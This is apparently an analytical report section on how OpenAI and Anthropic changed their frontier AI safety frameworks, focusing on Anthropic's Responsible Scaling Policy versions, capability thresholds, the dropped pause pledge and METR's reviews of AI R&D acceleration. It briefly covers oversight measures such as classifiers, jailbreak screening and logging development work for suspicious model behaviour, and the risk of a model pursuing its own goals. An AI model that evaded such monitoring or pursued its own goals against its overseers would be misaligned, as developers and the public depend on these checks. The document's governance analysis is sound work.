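A clearer case is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. Because OpenAI gave that label as its reason for publishing less, this was a reporting response in form. The label was also plausible, since OpenAI released the more capable o3 the same week, with a system card. No law required a report at the time. OpenAI's 2023 framework, which it replaced the day after GPT-4.1 came out, mentioned system cards as an existing practice but did not promise one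 for every model. OpenAI therefore departed more clearly from its usual practice than from a written rule. A wish to save time in a crowded market explains the decision at least as well as a wish to hide something.

Google used a different label, "experimental", when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. It published the model card only weeks later, after the public had started using the model. A trial release can produce useful evidence about a model, which supports Google's explanation that it was gathering feedback. But the label did not reduce the risks to users and third parties, which depend on who can use the model. Since Google did publish a card, competitive haste explains the delay better than an attempt to avoid reporting altogether.

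SB 53 has since made such labels less useful in California, because whether a developer must publish a transparency report depends on training compute, not on what the developer calls the model. Developers still have some choice over the report's form. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum can be sensible when two models are closely related, because it avoids repeating tests whose results still apply. But it also lets a developer report less by relying on old results for abilities that have changed.

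## Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes. Like OpenAI, Anthropic writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides what the results mean. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

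### AI Safety Levels and effective compute

The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and it required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the scheme so that an ASL refers only to a set of safeguards, while separate capability thresholds determine which set a model needs.

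Anthropic also tied its early testing to effective compute. It had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests needed a sixfold buffer, so they had to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 6 units, and a model with just under 1 unit passes. The next test comes at just under 4 units, where the model sets off the warning while still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point. Without a buffer, a model could pass at just under 6 units and go well past the danger point before the next test at just under 24.

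The October 2024 version dropped the buffer and extended the three-month interval to six. Anthropic's policy page, Anthropic (2026), lists lapses from the first year. One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, and one set wasn't designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic had therefore broken both rules in small ways before it relaxed them. It extended the interval because hurried tests were worse, which is a credible reason. Its reason for dropping the buffer is weaker. Anthropic said nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be, but this uncertainty is why a developer needs a safety margin, even if its size is partly a guess.

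The present policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" one. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, whereas the fourfold rule set a number. That rule would not have required much more testing, though, because effective compute quadruples about every six or seven months at the growth rates that implied a round of tests every three months under OpenAI's old rule.

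### The changes and the models they preceded

The table sets each main change to a threshold or safeguard beside the model that Anthropic was about to release or had just assessed.

| Date | Change | Model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (version 2.0) | Buffer dropped and test interval extended; ability to survive and copy itself unaided now leads to more tests, not to ASL-3; threshold for AI research added | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a week later |
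| March 2025 (2.1) | Threshold added for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Claude Opus 4 |
| 14 May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4, released eight days later |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards dropped; AI research threshold rewritten | Claude Opus 4.6, assessed two weeks earlier |
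| April 2026 (3.1) | AI research threshold tied to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Claude Mythos Preview |
| May 2026 (3.3) | Threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons revised | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 8 July 2026 (3.4) | AI research threshold excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, assessed as of 15 July |

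Anthropic releases models so often that almost any change would fall close to a release, so these dates alone are weak evidence. Some of the changes also added thresholds. The timing is stronger evidence when a change loosens a requirement that the next model is about to trigger, as in May 2025.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which no earlier model had needed. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule it out. The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Classifiers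 use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so the decision is good evidence that Anthropic was not simply trying to stay below its threshold. OpenAI made a similar precautionary choice for ChatGPT agent two months later.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a sophisticated state. It now also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompting method that gets around the model's restrictions) than through theft. It also said that few employees could carry out such a theft.

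The second argument is reasonable, but the first leaves out the possibility that one thief could publish the model and give everyone an unguarded copy. The change also helped Anthropic, since a company's own engineers are among the hardest attackers to defend against. Only Anthropic's internal security assessments from that spring could show whether it made the change because it could not meet the old standard in time.

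Anthropic now uses two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and still describes a user with basic training. CB-2 covers new kinds. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, a pool of perhaps a few hundred such specialists, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

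The March 2025 version of the higher threshold referred to substantial help for the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. The present wording is broader because it also covers private teams, but narrower because it requires a model to replace a specialist. A model that saves a weapons programme two years of work, but leaves it dependent on its human experts, gives substantial help without meeting that requirement. The change therefore can't be described simply as raising or lowering the threshold. Anthropic said that its latest revision, in May 2026, made the threshold track the threat better.

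A threshold also depends on working safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, says that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons as a result, though not above "low". The disclosure counts in favour of the new reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter review by thezvi, a frequent critic of AI companies, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself.

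### The end of the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), like earlier versions, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and stated that Anthropic could not commit to the recommendations by itself.

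Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause on rivals, by comparison, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model.

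Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has a clear lead over all competitors. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

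Neither promise applies to a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic cited to justify the change. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the change by pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is true, but a promise still has some force when a company can withdraw it, because withdrawing it is public and embarrassing. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing choices that had cost the company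 money, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content. These choices show that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but they don't replace a rule that outsiders can hold the company to.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not keep, and that the new reports are valuable even though they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

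### From an entry-level researcher to doubled progress

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper was the ability to dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Version 3.0 of the company's policy kept a threshold similar to the upper one, described as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

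Under the current text, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

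Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with a year in which compute grows threefold and better methods give another threefold gain, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve less. If it doubled the pace of improvement in methods, from threefold to ninefold a year, while compute still grew threefold, effective compute would grow 27 times. Since 27 is 9^1.5, that is 1.5 times the old rate of progress.

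In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold referred to the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. It described the update as minor, but the choice was consequential. In a late 2025 survey for Claude Opus 4.5, the heaviest users among its staff had reported a median productivity gain of about twofold. Taken at face value, that answer suggests Anthropic might already have reached the threshold if it had been based on productivity. The rate of progress is a better measure for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it also makes the threshold take longer to reach.

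The July revision settled another ambiguity the same way. If an index of capabilities keeps rising by 10 points a year but would have slowed to 5 without AI, the threshold is not met. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating.

### What replaced the tests

A test of dangerous ability is reassuring only when a model fails it. Once models solve nearly all the tasks, the test is saturated, and a high score can't distinguish a good assistant from a system that could run a research programme. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests of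 AI research had saturated by August.

Staff surveys filled part of the gap, but they are poor evidence. In informal polls in October 2026, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

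Anthropic now also relies on the trend in its models' benchmark scores, which it combines into its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table gives several estimates of how much faster progress has become.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
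| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| METR, including models from other companies | 1.4 times | Lorica |

The first figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the last two come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's own figures come from an 11-week study inside Anthropic, which also tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

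A threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's range, so an analyst can't tell from measurement alone whether Anthropic has crossed it. The answer depends on which models, benchmarks and baseline they choose. Anthropic makes those choices first, much as European carmakers prepared their own cars for the official test.

The August Risk Report shows that a small difference can decide whether a threshold has been crossed. It put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's own figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic,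 leaned towards thinking that they had not.

Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. The concern about helping other developers is serious, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word where it might have had data.

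### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, in filings for its stock market listing. Zinner compared the successive filings and found that Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

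The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This is useful because the research behind an acceleration is already over by the time it shows up in benchmark scores. Declaring the threshold met before any model had clearly crossed it resembles the precautionary decision on Opus 4. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because a company that sells shares can be sued over risks it failed to mention. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

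It is less clear what the declaration requires. The policy lists plans for this threshold, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Another plan is an automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had finished a version of it a month earlier and tested it against the company's public bug bounties, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But the promises to delay, and a duty to obtain outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, the duty of outside review may not apply. The promise to delay also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

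On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic had also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though Amodei said no safety incident had prompted this. These delays slow Anthropic's own work, and they count against the suspicion that it dropped its pledge so that it would never have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei nevertheless calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Unlike the old pledge, which set a condition in advance, this one depends on what the company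 believes at the time.

### One model under two texts

To check whether a rewritten threshold still means the same thing, evaluators can judge one model under both the old and new text, using the same evidence. This is more direct than looking at the reasons for the rewrite or its date, which can't settle the question. If the model meets the old threshold but not the new one, the threshold has risen, however good the reasons for rewriting it. The check is informative only for a model close to the threshold, because any two versions will give the same result for a very weak model.

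Claude Opus 4.6 is the best candidate because Anthropic assessed it just before version 3.0 and covered it again in the Risk Report that followed.

| Text | What a model had to do | Verdict on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, lower threshold | Fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| Version 3 | Replace the entire research staff, or be part of a doubling of AI progress | Not crossed |

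The second verdict is partly an inference. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and on 2 November it still said that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticizing the evidence, which doesn't mean it thought the model had crossed the threshold.

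The answer is therefore the same under both texts, but the margin changed. Opus 4.6 was close enough to the old threshold to worry Anthropic. A model meets the new threshold only if it can do the work of the whole research staff, not just its most junior member, or if progress doubles. Anthropic removed the lower threshold just as its models approached it. It concedes in the policy that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible.

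Removing the lower threshold had less effect than it might seem. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published such an analysis for Opus 4.6 anyway, and every Risk Report must now include one. But the removal did eliminate an early warning, which was backed at the time by Anthropic's pledge not to continue without adequate safeguards.

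Mythos 5.2 would be a harder test. Anthropic says the model does not seem close to replacing its whole research staff, but that leaves open whether it could do the job of one entry-level researcher. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant in October, which suggests the model could not. However, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic could answer the question by applying its March 2025 text to the model and publishing the result.
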